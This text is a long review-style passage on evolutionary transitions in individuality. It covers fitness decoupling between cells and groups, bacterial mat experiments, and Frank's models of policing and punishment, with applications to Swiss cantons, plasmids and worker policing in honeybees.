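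Single-cell founding also has an alternative explanation. *Testing the coordination hypothesis* (2024) examines the idea that cells with different genes may follow incompatible developmental programmes. Starting from one cell would then help cells work together even if none cheated.

*The resolution of evolutionary conflicts within species* (2024) reports a recent suggestion that resolving conflict played only a marginal part in transitions among relatives, such as the origin of multicellular bodies. The biologist Andrew Bourke accepts this only in a narrow sense. The model of Michod and Roze is compatible with both views, because its modifiers have little conflict to reduce in a small clone with few mutations and much more in a large body.

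Howe and colleagues suggest testing the two kinds of explanation by their different predictions. If early germ lines mainly prevent conflict, organisms that form germ cells late should carry more harmful mutations. If early germ lines mainly give the body more freedom to change, the genes that control early development should evolve more slowly in organisms without early germ lines. The first test would not be decisive, because the mitochondrial model also predicts that a late germ line accumulates more damage. Researchers would have to show that the extra mutations make cells divide faster at the body's expense.

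## Whether the fitness of a group can separate from the fitness of its members

In Michod and Roze's model, a germ line makes groups more successful while the average cell inside them multiplies more slowly. Michod calls this fitness decoupling. In 2003 he and Aurora Nedelcu wrote that during a transition in individuality "group fitness becomes decoupled from the fitness of its lower-level components". He has also described it as a transfer, or export, of fitness from the cells to the group. The philosopher Samir Okasha divided the process into three stages. At first, a group's fitness is the average fitness of its members. Later, it is a separate quantity but still proportional to that average. By the end of the transition, it is no longer proportional.

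Critics reply that group fitness and member fitness are the same growth rate. In their view, one seems to rise while the other falls only because biologists measure them over different periods.

### Counting cells and counting groups

The claim relies on a distinction that John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler drew in 1988 between two senses of multilevel selection. In the first, MLS1, a group's fitness is the number of offspring its members have, as in the example with two groups of ten. In the second, MLS2, a group's fitness is the number of new groups it founds.

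Suppose one group sheds 600 cells and another sheds 400. If every new group starts with 100 cells, the first group founds six new groups and the second founds four, so the ratio of offspring groups is the same as the ratio of offspring cells. But if the first group sheds its cells in clumps of 300 and the second in clumps of 100, the first founds two new groups and the second founds four. The second group then has more offspring groups even though the first has more offspring cells.

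In the decoupling model, as *A coarse-graining account of individuality* describes it, a transition in individuality is a shift from MLS1 to MLS2. Michod thinks the shift happens when a modifier such as the germ line spreads.

### Mats that evolved to hold fewer cells

The best-known evidence comes from the bacterial mats that Rose and colleagues later used to study mixing. A mat could reproduce only through non-sticky mutants whose descendants turned sticky again, so Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) asked whether these defectors could serve as a primitive germ line in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*.

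In a first trial, 120 lineages went through this cycle independently. All died out by the sixth generation, mostly because the mats had not produced non-sticky cells in time. The team then grouped lineages into populations of eight and let survivors replace those that died. Each population had about five replacements per generation, so selection among lineages was strong. After ten generations, the team compared 14 evolved clones with 15 ancestral ones.

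The evolved lineages left more offspring mats, and each mat held fewer cells. The increase in offspring mats was only just statistically significant (P = 0.039). Lineages that switched more reliably between cell types left more mats, but how well single cells competed did not predict a lineage's success. In the most successful lineage, a DNA repair gene was faulty, so copying errors often added or removed a letter in a run of seven identical DNA letters. These errors turned stickiness off, and later ones turned it on again. Hammerschmidt and colleagues concluded that the fitness of lineages had decoupled from the fitness of cells.

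They also ran a control in which only sticky cells passed from vial to vial. Those lineages left more mats too, but their mats held more cells than before, and they produced non-sticky cells later and less often. Switching therefore evolved in opposite directions, depending on whether the mats needed it to reproduce. This is good evidence that selection between lineages shaped the trait, but weaker evidence that the cells lost fitness, because the team counted mats over a whole life cycle but counted cells inside a single mat.

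### Why the growth rates must agree

Three of the experiment's four authors now agree that this comparison was not valid. With two colleagues, they re-examined it as Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022), in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*. They distinguish three ways to measure a cell's fitness:

- Within-group fitness is how fast cells multiply inside one group, ignoring the birth and death of groups.
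- Counterfactual fitness is how fast they would multiply if they never formed groups.
- Whole-cycle fitness is how fast the total number of cells grows over many generations of groups, counting every birth and death of cells and groups.

The number of cells per mat is a within-group measure. Suppose that each ancestral mat holds 1,000 cells and is replaced by one new mat per cycle, while each evolved mat holds 700 cells and is replaced by two. If both lineages start with ten mats, then after three cycles the ancestral lineage still has ten mats, with 10,000 cells in total, and the evolved lineage has 80 mats, with 56,000 cells. The evolved cells have lower within-group fitness but more descendants. In both lineages, the number of cells and the number of mats grow by the same factor each cycle.

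This is easy to see when all groups are the same size. Bourrat and colleagues proved it in three steps for populations with groups of many sizes.

1. Let mᵢ be the number of groups that have nᵢ cells each. In every time step, fixed proportions of the groups of each size grow, shrink or die, and each group founds a fixed average number of new groups.
2. With fixed rates, the mix of group sizes eventually settles down. (This follows from the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices without negative entries.) From then on, the number of groups of every size grows by the same factor R per step. Group fitness is the long-run growth rate, ln R.
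3. The total number of cells is the sum of nᵢmᵢ over all sizes. Each mᵢ grows by the factor R and each nᵢ stays the same, so the sum also grows by R. The cells' whole-cycle fitness is therefore ln R too.

A small example shows why the condition that the sizes settle down matters. Suppose that every cell divides once a day. When a single cell divides, its two daughters stay together as a pair. When a cell in a pair divides, one daughter stays in the pair and the other leaves as a single cell. If we count a single cell as a group of one, a population that starts from one cell grows as follows.

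| Day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 21 | 43 |
| Cells | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

On the first day the cells double but the number of groups stays the same, and on the second day the groups triple. By the sixth day there are about 1.5 cells per group, and the numbers of cells and groups both roughly double every day. Someone who measured only the first day would find a difference between cell and group fitness that does not last.

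If groups could grow forever, the number of cells could keep increasing faster than the number of groups, and the two kinds of fitness would separate. Bourrat and colleagues consider this unrealistic. Their proof also assumes that the rates never change, so crowding has no effect, and that all the cells are genetically alike.

The model therefore contains no defectors, which limits its use for studying conflict. In a mixed clump, a defector can leave more descendants than a neighboring cooperator, even if the total number of cells increases exactly as fast as the number of clumps. The proof rules out a lasting gap between the fitness of groups and the average fitness of their members, but it does not cover fitness differences among members, which conflict mediators reduce.

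The equality was already known. In the published peer review, the editor and reviewers said that Michod had noted it in 2005 and that Bourrat had published it in 2015. Bourrat and colleagues agreed and presented their contribution as a more general proof.

### The fitness a cell would have alone

Shelton and Michod (2020), in *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, accept that cell fitness and group fitness are the same by definition in their model of groups of identical cells. In their account, group fitness decouples instead from counterfactual fitness.

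The model is inspired by the relatives of *Volvox*. A cell can put more effort into growth, but this makes it more likely to die. Belonging to a large colony lowers the risk of death, which lets its cells grow faster.

A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose a cell puts a share g of its effort into growth and has 10g offspring if it survives. Alone, it survives with probability 1 − g, so the best g is 0.5, which gives 2.5 offspring on average. If a colony halves the risk of death, the best g becomes 1. As g evolves from 0.5 to 1, the cell's average number of offspring in the colony rises from 3.75 to 5, while its counterfactual fitness, the average number it would have alone, falls from 2.5 to 0.

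Shelton and Michod assume that only selection due to real group effects can make cells worse at living alone. They split the change in a trait into the part that would have happened among solitary cells and an extra part that depends on the group. For the fast deer, the extra part is zero, as it should be.

Counterfactual fitness makes the decoupling claim true but much weaker. The cells in the example have more offspring than their ancestors did, so they have not given up any fitness to the colony. Bourrat and colleagues add that a hypothetical quantity cannot be transferred and does not affect what evolves. They illustrate this with snowflake yeast, whose cells stay attached after dividing and form clusters. Long cells pack better into a cluster than round ones, but a free-living cell does better if it is round. Long cells would evolve in clusters in the same way even if they were also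 better at living alone.

Michod thinks the word "transfer" describes altruism, which lowers the cell's fitness and raises the group's, though he grants that the word may wrongly suggest a fixed amount of fitness to pass around.

The reviewers were divided. Corina Tarnita had always found fitness decoupling "either non-sensical or meaningless", depending on how one defines fitness. Matthew Herron objected that Bourrat and colleagues were criticising a version of the idea that Michod himself had rejected. The editor, Will Ratcliff, pointed out that the snowflake yeast he works on had evolved traits that help clusters but slow the growth of cells. He argued that such a drop in counterfactual fitness shows that selection has acted on the clusters.

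Ratcliff's argument seems right, but a drop in counterfactual fitness does not show that a group has become an individual. Bourrat and colleagues note that this fitness can also fall when the members of a population merely come to depend on having neighbours. *From fitness-centered to trait-centered explanations* likewise argues that this way of identifying transitions is too weak.

Biologists also have not agreed on how to measure counterfactual fitness. They could shake a culture so that groups can't form, or undo the mutations that hold groups together. The closest measure in the mat experiment was the growth rate of non-sticky cells in shaken wells, which did not change significantly, so the experiment does not clearly show decoupling in Shelton and Michod's sense either.

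### Breaking a trade-off

Bourrat and colleagues would rather study traits than fitness. A trade-off stops an organism from doing two things well at once. They suggest that groups often begin by finding the best compromise between the two, and that later mutations let them escape the trade-off.

Their main example is cyanobacteria, which get energy from light. Many of them also take nitrogen from the air, using an enzyme that oxygen disables. Photosynthesis produces oxygen, so one cell can't do both at once. Some single-celled species photosynthesise by day and fix nitrogen by night. *Trichodesmium*, which grows in filaments, does both at the same time in different cells that look alike. *Anabaena* has specialised cells that only fix nitrogen, which they exchange for carbon compounds from their neighbours. It does better at both tasks than *Trichodesmium*. A single cell could not escape the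 trade-off this way because it has no neighbours to share the work with.

In the team's model, cells divide their effort between growth and the survival of the group. Most mutations that improve one make the other worse, but a few improve both. At first, groups evolve quickly along this trade-off, so group fitness rises while counterfactual fitness falls. Once groups reach the best compromise, further improvement depends on the rare mutations that improve both, and counterfactual fitness need not fall further. Apparent decoupling may therefore be temporary, and some transitions may skip it.

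The mats loosely fit this account. Most of the 14 evolved lineages persisted better but had fewer cells, while two persisted better without losing cells. Bourrat and colleagues attribute this to the genetic switch, but the 2014 team found that switch in only one lineage, so it may not explain both cases.

Breaking a trade-off does not prove that a transition has occurred. One reviewer pointed out that a herd of zebras could evolve a better way to forage together without the herd becoming an individual. Bourrat and colleagues accepted this and tentatively suggested that breaking a trade-off might still be necessary for a complete transition. Ratcliff and the reviewers doubted that it was necessary. They saw both approaches as providing useful clues, but thought that interpreting them required further knowledge of the traits involved.

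### Groups that the environment creates

The mats' life cycle depended on intervention by researchers. In 2020 Black, Bourrat and Rainey proposed that natural conditions can also sustain such a life cycle, an idea they call ecological scaffolding. In *Individuality Through Ecology*, cells live in separate patches with limited food, and from time to time some of them disperse and settle empty patches. The patches then vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, even though the cells have evolved no adaptations for this. According to *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, a patch can also be a living host with its symbionts.

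Suppose one cell settles each patch, food runs out when there are about 1,000 cells, half the cells then die each day, and the survivors disperse on day 20. A strain that doubles every day reaches 1,024 cells on day 10 and is down to a single cell by day 20. A strain that doubles every two days reaches 1,024 cells on day 20. The fast strain would outcompete the slow strain in any shared patch, but the slow strain settles far more new patches. Within-group fitness therefore falls as slow growth evolves, while whole-cycle fitness rises. The time between dispersals is the only cause of this apparent decoupling.

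Black and colleagues presented their model as a way for groups that lack the properties natural selection requires to acquire them. Michod disagrees, pointing out that the patches in the model inherit these properties from the cells that settle them, as groups do in every model of multilevel selection. The two sides are closer than they seem, since both start with ordinary cells in groups and ask how the groups change.

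### The mats ten years later

In *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* (2025), Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues took the most successful lineage from the 2014 experiment through ten more generations. They also repaired its faulty gene to make a version without the switch. Each version grew in both standard and larger vials, with 48 lineages per treatment. This time the team measured fitness as the chance that a lineage survives another full life cycle, because growth within one vial covers too short a period.

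Lineages with the switch rarely died out in standard vials, while those without it often did. In the large vials, all the lineages without the switch would have died out by the third generation if one of them had not acquired a mutation in another repair gene. The mutation restored rapid switching, and that lineage's descendants took over all 48 vials. When the team reversed the mutation, the advantage disappeared.

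The lineages with the switch in standard vials started out best, but after the third generation their mats collapsed more often and they switched less reliably. Doulcier and colleagues think this probably happened because so few lineages died. That left few vacancies for better lineages to fill, so selection acted mostly among the cells inside each lineage. If they are right, a trait that benefits the group can decay once it has made group deaths rare.

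Some recent papers still use the older language despite these arguments. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* (2026) describes fitness as "exported" to the higher-level unit, and *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity* (2025) recommends teaching students that fitness must move to the new level. Dinah Davison and Michod extended the idea to human culture in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (2025). They argue that because human groups have no clear way of reproducing as groups, fitness at the higher level belongs to sets of cultural traditions, such as those involved in hunting large game.

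### When a group can be said to have a goal

Biologists often describe an animal as if it were trying to maximise its fitness. In 2009 Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen found that the same description is justified for a group only when its members are clones or when something completely represses competition among them.

The Price equation helps explain why. Its within-group part is zero if the members of each group are identical (F = 1) or if defectors have no advantage inside their group. Selection then depends only on differences between groups. In all other cases, selection produces a compromise between what helps the group and what helps some members against others.

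The fine in the example with two groups of ten only halved the defectors' advantage, so it did not turn the groups into units that maximise their own fitness. Strictly, the result excludes even animal bodies, because their cells mutate, although most bodies come very close to qualifying. The result doesn't depend on decoupling, because it concerns selection within groups, not whether cells and groups grow at different rates.

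### What a mediator changes

If the fitness of a group and the fitness of its average member can't separate in the long run, a mediator can't work by moving fitness from one to the other. In Michod and Roze's main example, the germ line gives both a cooperating founder and its group more descendants in the next generation of groups. It reduces defectors' chance to multiply at their neighbours' expense among the cells that found new groups.

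A mediator can therefore be good for the average member, even if it slows cell division or makes cells unable to live alone. It can also be bad for the average member if it does more harm than it prevents. A biologist can test whether a trait mediates conflict by comparing groups with and without it, measuring how much the members of each group differ in reproduction and how closely new groups resemble the old ones. The biologist must follow the trait's carriers over several generations of groups to learn whether it will spread, because counting cells inside one group can give the wrong answer.

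## Policing that pays the members who do it

Which members do the policing matters a great deal among animals or people, but hardly at all among the cells in Michod and Roze's model, because those cells are nearly identical. In 1995 Frank argued that self-restraint among relatives is not enough for complex societies to evolve, and that members also have to police one another. His model gives the conditions under which a member that polices has more offspring than the population average, even though its neighbours get the same benefit without policing.

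### What competition costs a group

Imagine herders who share a pasture. A herder who grazes more animals than the others gets a larger share of the grass, but overgrazing reduces how much grass there is. Frank gives each member a competitiveness z and writes z̄ for the average in its group, itself included. Its fitness is

w = (z/z̄)(1 − z̄).

The first factor is the member's share, and the second is what the group produces after losses to competition. We can find the equilibrium level of competitiveness by considering the effect of a small mutation in z.

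1. A mutant raises its z by a small amount ε. Its relatedness to the group is r, so z̄ rises by rε.
2. Its share grows by a proportion (1 − r)ε/z.
3. The group's output falls by a proportion rε/(1 − z).
4. Competitiveness stops changing when the two are equal, which happens at z = 1 − r.

Output is then 1 − z, so everyone's fitness is r. Members of a clonal group don't compete and have a fitness of 1. Ten full siblings, with an r of 0.55, lose 45 per cent of what they could have produced, and ten strangers, with an r of 0.1, lose 90 per cent.

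### A mutant that polices

Frank then adds policing. A member that polices with effort a pays a cost of ca. If the average effort in its group is ā, the group shares out that fraction of its resources fairly, and members compete only for the rest. Fitness becomes

w = [ā − ca + (1 − ā)z/z̄] [1 − (1 − ā)z̄].

Suppose that nobody polices and competitiveness has settled at 1 − r. A rare mutant then appears that polices with effort a and otherwise competes like everyone else. Average effort in its group is ra, so the first bracket comes to 1 − ca and the second to r[1 + (1 − r)a]. The mutant's fitness is

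r(1 − ca)[1 + (1 − r)a],

while the rest of the population has a fitness of r. If a is small, policing raises fitness by a proportion (1 − r)a and lowers it by a proportion ca. The mutant therefore spreads when

r < 1 − c.

The table shows a mutant that polices fully, with an a of 1 and a c of 0.25.

| Relatedness r | Fitness without policing | Output of the mutant's group | Mutant's fitness | Does it spread? |
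|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.1425 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.7425 | no |

A mutation this large needs an r below about 0.67, while one of small effect needs only an r below 0.75.

In the first row, the group could be ten unrelated individuals, including one mutant. The other nine do no policing and have a fitness of 0.19 each, so the mutant has the lowest fitness in the group. It still spreads because members of all the other groups have a fitness of only 0.10. In the terms of the Price equation, selection acts against policing within groups and favours it between groups.

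### Why low relatedness favours policing

If we leave out the cost, the mutant gains 0.09 at both ends of the table, because output rises by that amount. Among ten strangers, competition destroys a great deal, and one police member out of ten recovers a tenth of it. Among very close relatives, competition destroys little, and the mutant and its relatives recover most of it. But 0.09 nearly doubles a fitness of 0.10 and adds only a tenth to a fitness of 0.90, which is already high because close relatives restrain themselves.

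The mutant's loss, however, differs between the two groups. It gives up a quarter of the fitness it would otherwise have, which is about 0.05 among the strangers and 0.25 among the relatives. The model therefore assumes that policing reduces a member's fitness least where everyone is doing badly. El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010) questioned this assumption in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*. When they removed it, selection favoured policing only at intermediate relatedness.

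A small change to Frank's formula shows why. If policing lowers a member's fitness by a fixed amount c, instead of by a proportion, a little policing spreads when r(1 − r) is greater than c. This product is largest when r is 0.5 and small when r is near 0 or 1. If c is 0.1, r has to be between about 0.11 and 0.89, so policing just fails to spread among ten strangers, whose r is 0.1. Among a hundred strangers, r(1 − r) is about 0.01, so almost any c is too large.

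Which version is right depends on what animals lose by policing. Frank assumes a proportional loss, as when an animal that spends a tenth of its day policing loses a tenth of what it would have gathered. But a bite from a neighbour may do as much harm in a poor group as in a rich one. Frank's conclusion that unrelated animals police most readily is therefore safest where policing mainly takes time.

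El Mouden and colleagues also found that large groups and competition between relatives make policing harder to evolve. The effect of competition resembles Taylor's result for helping, in which the extra survivors in a more productive group mostly displace their own relatives. Policing persisted more readily than it spread from scratch, so a species that has it today might not easily evolve it again.

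In *The evolution of competition and policing*, Brandvain and Wade (2007) accept Frank's condition but object to treating policing as an alternative to kin selection. They model the genes for competing and policing in families of full siblings and half siblings. Their formulas give the largest fitness loss at which a little policing can spread.

| | Half siblings (r = 0.25) | Full siblings (r = 0.5) |
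|---|---|---|
| Highest cost if competitiveness is 0.5 in both | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Competitiveness that evolves without policing | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Highest cost at that competitiveness | 0.75 | 0.50 |

At the same level of competition, full siblings can sustain twice as much policing as half siblings, because more of the benefit goes to relatives that also police. But half siblings compete so much harder that they can sustain more policing overall. Relatedness therefore favors policing directly but also reduces the conflict that makes it worthwhile. Brandvain and Wade conclude that policing evolves by the same process as altruism, even though it holds groups together in a different way.

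### Competing harder under the police

Once policing starts to spread in Frank's model, competitiveness evolves too. If competing does not itself reduce fitness, competitiveness rises, and at full policing it approaches (1 − r)/[r(1 − c)]. The next table shows the results for ten strangers with c = 0.25, assuming that competitiveness has time to adjust at each level of policing.

| Policing effort | Competitiveness | Competition that escapes the police | Group output | Fitness |
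|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 5.4 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Frank suggests thinking of the extra competitiveness as effort to evade policing, which cancels most of the early benefit. Policing half of all interactions reduces the damage to the group by only 7 per cent, and most of the improvement comes when nearly all interactions are policed. Further policing still benefits the members who do it at every stage, because the condition r < 1 − c does not depend on the current level of policing.

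Members of a fully policed group are therefore far more competitive than members of a group without policing. If policing suddenly stopped, a competitiveness of 12 would be many times the level needed to destroy the group. Frank compares this to a deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless at depth but makes it burst at the surface.

The result depends on the assumption that competing doesn't itself lower a member's fitness, which Frank himself considers unrealistic. When he dropped that assumption, policing and competitiveness usually both settled at intermediate levels. A little policing could still make members compete harder, but under heavy policing, competing mostly wasted effort, so competitiveness fell again. When competing lowered fitness more, members also policed less, since there was less competition to suppress.

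El Mouden and colleagues found that full policing depends on another assumption, that the police prevent all the damage from the competition they suppress. Suppose suppressed competitors get no extra share but still do half their usual damage, as herders might if they trampled the grass while quarrelling. In Frank's formula, policing among the ten strangers would then stop at an effort of about 0.62. Beyond that level, members would gain so little from competing that they would restrain themselves, and they would lose more from extra policing than they gained.

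### Why the strongest do most of the work

Frank also let members differ in strength or resources, and he assumed these differences came from chance rather than genes. All members then competed equally hard, but small differences in resources led to large differences in policing.

In one example, half of each group has 7.5 per cent more resources than average and the other half has 7.5 per cent less. Policing costs 0.1 per unit of effort. Average effort is 0.75, with the better-resourced half contributing 1.5 and the other half contributing nothing.

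This happens because better policing benefits everyone in the same proportion, but a given amount of policing uses a smaller fraction of a strong member's resources. So strong members keep adding effort until they have no more left than anyone else. They start with 1.075, use 0.15 on policing and keep 0.925, the same as the weaker members. When each unit of policing uses few resources, it takes a lot of effort to use up a small surplus. If each unit used 0.5 instead, the same surplus would raise effort by only 0.15.

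The strong members gain no fitness advantage from this arrangement, although they control the group. Frank later added that strong members can control weak ones more easily, and have more to gain if they do most of the group's reproducing. His result comes from numerical calculations. He expected that with larger differences in resources, members below some cut-off would do no policing, but he had no proof.

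### Police and civilians

A member that cooperates but leaves the policing to others is a second-order free rider. In the group of ten strangers, the mutant's nine neighbours are in this position. The table shows the effect of more members policing fully at a cost of 0.25, with competitiveness held at 0.9.

| Police in the group | Fitness of each police member | Fitness of each civilian |
|---|---|---|
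| 0 | – | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Civilians always have higher fitness than the police in their group. Yet a civilian in a group with one police member would raise its fitness from 0.19 to 0.21 by becoming police too. In a group with two, switching would slightly lower a civilian's fitness from 0.28. Free riding therefore limits the number of police but doesn't eliminate them.

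Brandvain and Wade found stable mixtures of this kind in their genetic model. Suppose full siblings compete at a fixed level of 0.5 and full policing costs 0.3. Carriers of one copy of a policing gene police at half strength, and carriers of two copies police fully. By their formula, the population settles at about 17 per cent full police, 49 per cent half-strength police and 34 per cent civilians. Competitors of different strengths can coexist in the same way.

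New mutations can upset these mixtures and eventually take the population to the outcome Frank predicts, but only if mutations of suitable size occur in both traits and in the right order. Brandvain and Wade estimate that this takes on the order of 1/μ² generations, where μ is the mutation rate. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, that would be ten billion generations, and few species last that long. The time may be shorter in large populations, where suitable mutants appear more often. Still, the estimate suggests that related species may differ in how much they police simply because they are at different stages of this process.

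### Punishment that pays only later

In these models, members that police others benefit immediately because stopping a competitor leaves more for the group. Frank distinguishes this from punishment, which brings no immediate benefit to the punisher or its group. For example, an animal that attacks a thief after the food is gone spends energy and risks injury, and it benefits only if the attack changes what happens later.

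His model of ostracism shows how such punishment can start. Group life has two periods.

1. In the first period, each member acts selfishly with probability z and otherwise cooperates. Cooperating lowers its fitness by a fraction C.
2. Cooperators can pay to drive selfish members out of the group, or kill them. The cost to each rises with its effort, with the number of selfish members and with a factor c.
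3. In the second period, those who remain act as they did before. The expelled members get nothing, and the rest enjoy a more cooperative group.

If K is the weight of the second period relative to the first, a little ostracism spreads from zero when

c < K(C − r)/(1 − C).

If C is 0.3 and the two periods have equal weight, ostracism can spread among ten strangers when c is below 0.29. The limit falls to 0.14 when r is 0.2, and ostracism cannot spread when r is 0.3 or above, because relatives already cooperate more and those they drive out may carry the same gene for punishing. If the second period has no weight, punishing never benefits the punisher. If it has five times the weight of the first, perhaps because groups stay together for a long time, the limit on c for ten strangers is five times as high.

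Second-order free riders do better than punishers inside each group in this model too, but groups with more punishers do better in the second period. Frank says this only "partly overcomes" the problem. A punisher's share of the future benefit may be as little as 1/n in a group of n strangers. Punishers also lose little where selfishness is common, because the model sets their loss as a fraction of a first-period payoff that is already small. El Mouden and colleagues' first objection to the policing model therefore seems to apply here too.

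In Frank's model, members never change their behaviour. In 2004 Gardner and West studied what happens if they can, and concluded that relatedness is not crucial for explaining cooperation through punishment. Higher relatedness directly works against punishing. Punishment evolves if individuals who punish more also receive more cooperation, which can happen if animals or people cooperate more with partners who are likely to punish them. A punisher then gets a benefit that the free riders beside it do not, so the second-order problem largely disappears. This explanation requires members to recognise likely punishers, which is plausible for people and some other animals but hardly for genes or cells.

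How much a punisher loses also depends on how many others punish. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, point out that individuals in most models punish without coordinating, whereas people often gang up on free riders when it is worthwhile. In their model, coordinated punishment can spread even when punishers are rare.

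### Police budgets in Switzerland

Kümmerli (2011), in *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies*, compared the 26 cantons of Switzerland, which run their own police forces but share a criminal code. He measured defection by registered crimes per person and policing effort by police spending per person.

Relatedness was harder to measure, so Kümmerli used an index of similarity instead, which is lower in cantons with more inhabitants and a larger share of foreign residents. The idea is that people evolved in small groups of relatives and still cooperate more when those around them seem similar.

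Police spending and registered crime differ widely between cantons. Geneva, where 39 per cent of residents were foreign, spent about 790 francs per person on police and registered 141 crimes per 1,000 people in 2009. Appenzell Innerrhoden, with fewer than 16,000 inhabitants, spent about 240 francs and registered 27.

| Comparison across cantons | Predicted | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity and crime in 2009, adjusted for police spending | negative | −0.81 |
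| Similarity and police spending in 2009 | negative | −0.54 |
| Police spending and crime in 2009 | negative | +0.70 |
| Changes in police spending and in crime, 2005 to 2007 | negative | −0.44 |

The first two results also held in 2005 and 2007. The third has the wrong sign, probably because cantons with more crime hire more police. Kümmerli therefore looked at changes over time. In the 16 cantons where police spending rose, registered crime fell by an average of 3.6 per 1,000 people. In the six where spending fell, crime rose by 1.8 per 1,000, with an uncertainty of 2.3. This fits the theory, but the data cover only 22 cantons and a single interval, and the correlation is only just statistically significant (P = 0.04). Economists who studied changes in police numbers around elections and after a terrorist attack have found stronger evidence that police reduce crime.

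The study is a weak test of Frank's model. Relatedness in the model's sense is practically zero in every canton, because even the smallest has thousands of mostly unrelated inhabitants, so the model would predict no difference between cantons. It predicts a difference only with the extra assumption about similarity. Large cantons with many foreign residents also differ from small rural ones in wealth, nightlife and the number of visitors. Kümmerli grants that similarity might matter for another reason, because people in small, stable communities meet again and care about their reputations. He also warns that correlations cannot establish causes, and proposes experiments that vary how similar people seem to one another.

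Swiss police officers also receive salaries from taxes, so they don't make the personal sacrifice that makes policing puzzling in Frank's model. We can learn little from the data about how policing first evolves among individuals who do make that sacrifice.

### Plasmids that limit their own copying

Plasmids are small loops of DNA, found in bacteria, that copy themselves separately from the bacterium's chromosome. Many carry useful genes, such as those for antibiotic resistance. But too many copies slow the host's growth, and too few make it likely that a daughter cell gets none. Some plasmids, such as R1, produce an inhibitor that slows the copying of every plasmid in the cell, and they produce more of it as the number of copies rises.

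Kentzoglanakis, García López and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of Collective Restraint*, simulated plasmids that spread only when their host bacterium divides. As in Frank's model, two traits vary, here how fast a plasmid copies itself and how much inhibitor it makes. The model adds a third trait, obedience, which is how strongly a plasmid responds to the inhibitor. A plasmid could in principle cheat by making plenty of inhibitor and ignoring it, which would slow its neighbours' copying but not its own.

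In 50 runs that began without any inhibitor or obedience, both evolved. Hosts then divided more often and died less often than in simulations without this control, and fewer daughter cells ended up without plasmids. When the team mixed established police with selfish plasmids that did not respond to the inhibitor, the selfish plasmids quickly disappeared, even when both types started out in the same cells.

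Policing evolved here although the plasmids in each cell were close relatives, with about ten times as much variation between cells as within them. This is consistent with the rule that low relatedness favours policing, because producing the inhibitor carried no fitness penalty in these runs. With c at zero, Frank's condition holds for any r below 1. Even identical plasmids sometimes copy themselves too often or too rarely by chance, and the inhibitor can correct this, unlike fixed self-restraint, because its signal gets stronger as the number of plasmids rises.

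When the team made the inhibitor a burden on the host, plasmids evolved to make less of it. Their obedience to it rose slightly and their basic copying rate fell, so restraint replaced some of the policing. Control of copying became less precise, hosts divided more slowly, and more daughter cells received no plasmids.

The simulations also capped all three traits. Without caps, the team expects faster copying and stronger control to keep driving each other up until the burden of making the molecules involved stops them. Competitiveness also rises under policing in Frank's model, but there it levels off even when competing carries no penalty.

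## Worker policing in bees, wasps and ants

Honeybee workers police one another by eating one another's eggs. In most species of bees, wasps and ants that have queens and workers, the workers can't mate but still have functional ovaries. Unfertilised eggs develop into males, so a worker can have sons. Only the queen can lay fertilised eggs, which develop into females, either workers or new queens. Yet only about one honeybee male in a thousand is a worker's son, because few workers lay eggs and other workers eat most of those eggs.

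In Frank's model, policing is beneficial because it leaves the group with more to share. A worker bee can benefit from policing even if her colony produces no more offspring, because eating other workers' eggs changes which males the colony raises.

### Brothers and nephews

The males in a worker's colony are either her brothers, who are the queen's sons, or her nephews, who are the sons of other workers. A male has no father, so all his genes come from his mother. A worker's relatedness to a male is the chance that she carries a copy of any given gene of his. Suppose the queen has mated with k unrelated males, who each father an equal share of her daughters.

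1. A brother gets his genes from the queen. The worker carries half of the queen's genes, so her relatedness to him is 1/2.
2. A nephew gets his genes from the worker's sister. Half of the sister's genes come from the queen, and the worker shares half of those, which contributes 1/4.
3. The sister's other genes come from her father. Males have only one copy of each gene, so a father passes the same genes to all his daughters. The worker has the same father with probability 1/k, which contributes 1/(2k).

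Her relatedness to a nephew is therefore 1/4 + 1/(2k). This is less than 1/2 when k is greater than 2.

| Queen's mates, k | Relatedness to brothers | Relatedness to nephews | Does relatedness alone favour policing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | no |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | neutral |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | yes |

If some males father more daughters than others, k is the effective number of mates, which is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares of the daughters. A queen with two mates that father 80 and 20 per cent of her daughters has a k of 1.5. Biologists often halve all the relatedness values to allow for a male's smaller contribution to later generations, but this doesn't affect the comparison.

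A worker's relatedness to her own son is 1, whatever the value of k. Workers may therefore gain from laying eggs even where they gain from eating other workers' eggs.

*Evolution of worker policing* (Olejarz, Allen and colleagues, 2016) traces the argument to C. K. Starr, who made it in 1984 without a formal model. Two genetic models published in 1987 and 1988 confirmed the threshold of two mates.

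### Moving eggs between colonies

Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, so honeybee workers should police. Ratnieks and Visscher (1989) tested this in *Worker policing in the honeybee* by giving colonies male eggs from both workers and queens. In such experiments, researchers use forceps to move eggs into test cells, usually in an unrelated colony, and later count the survivors.

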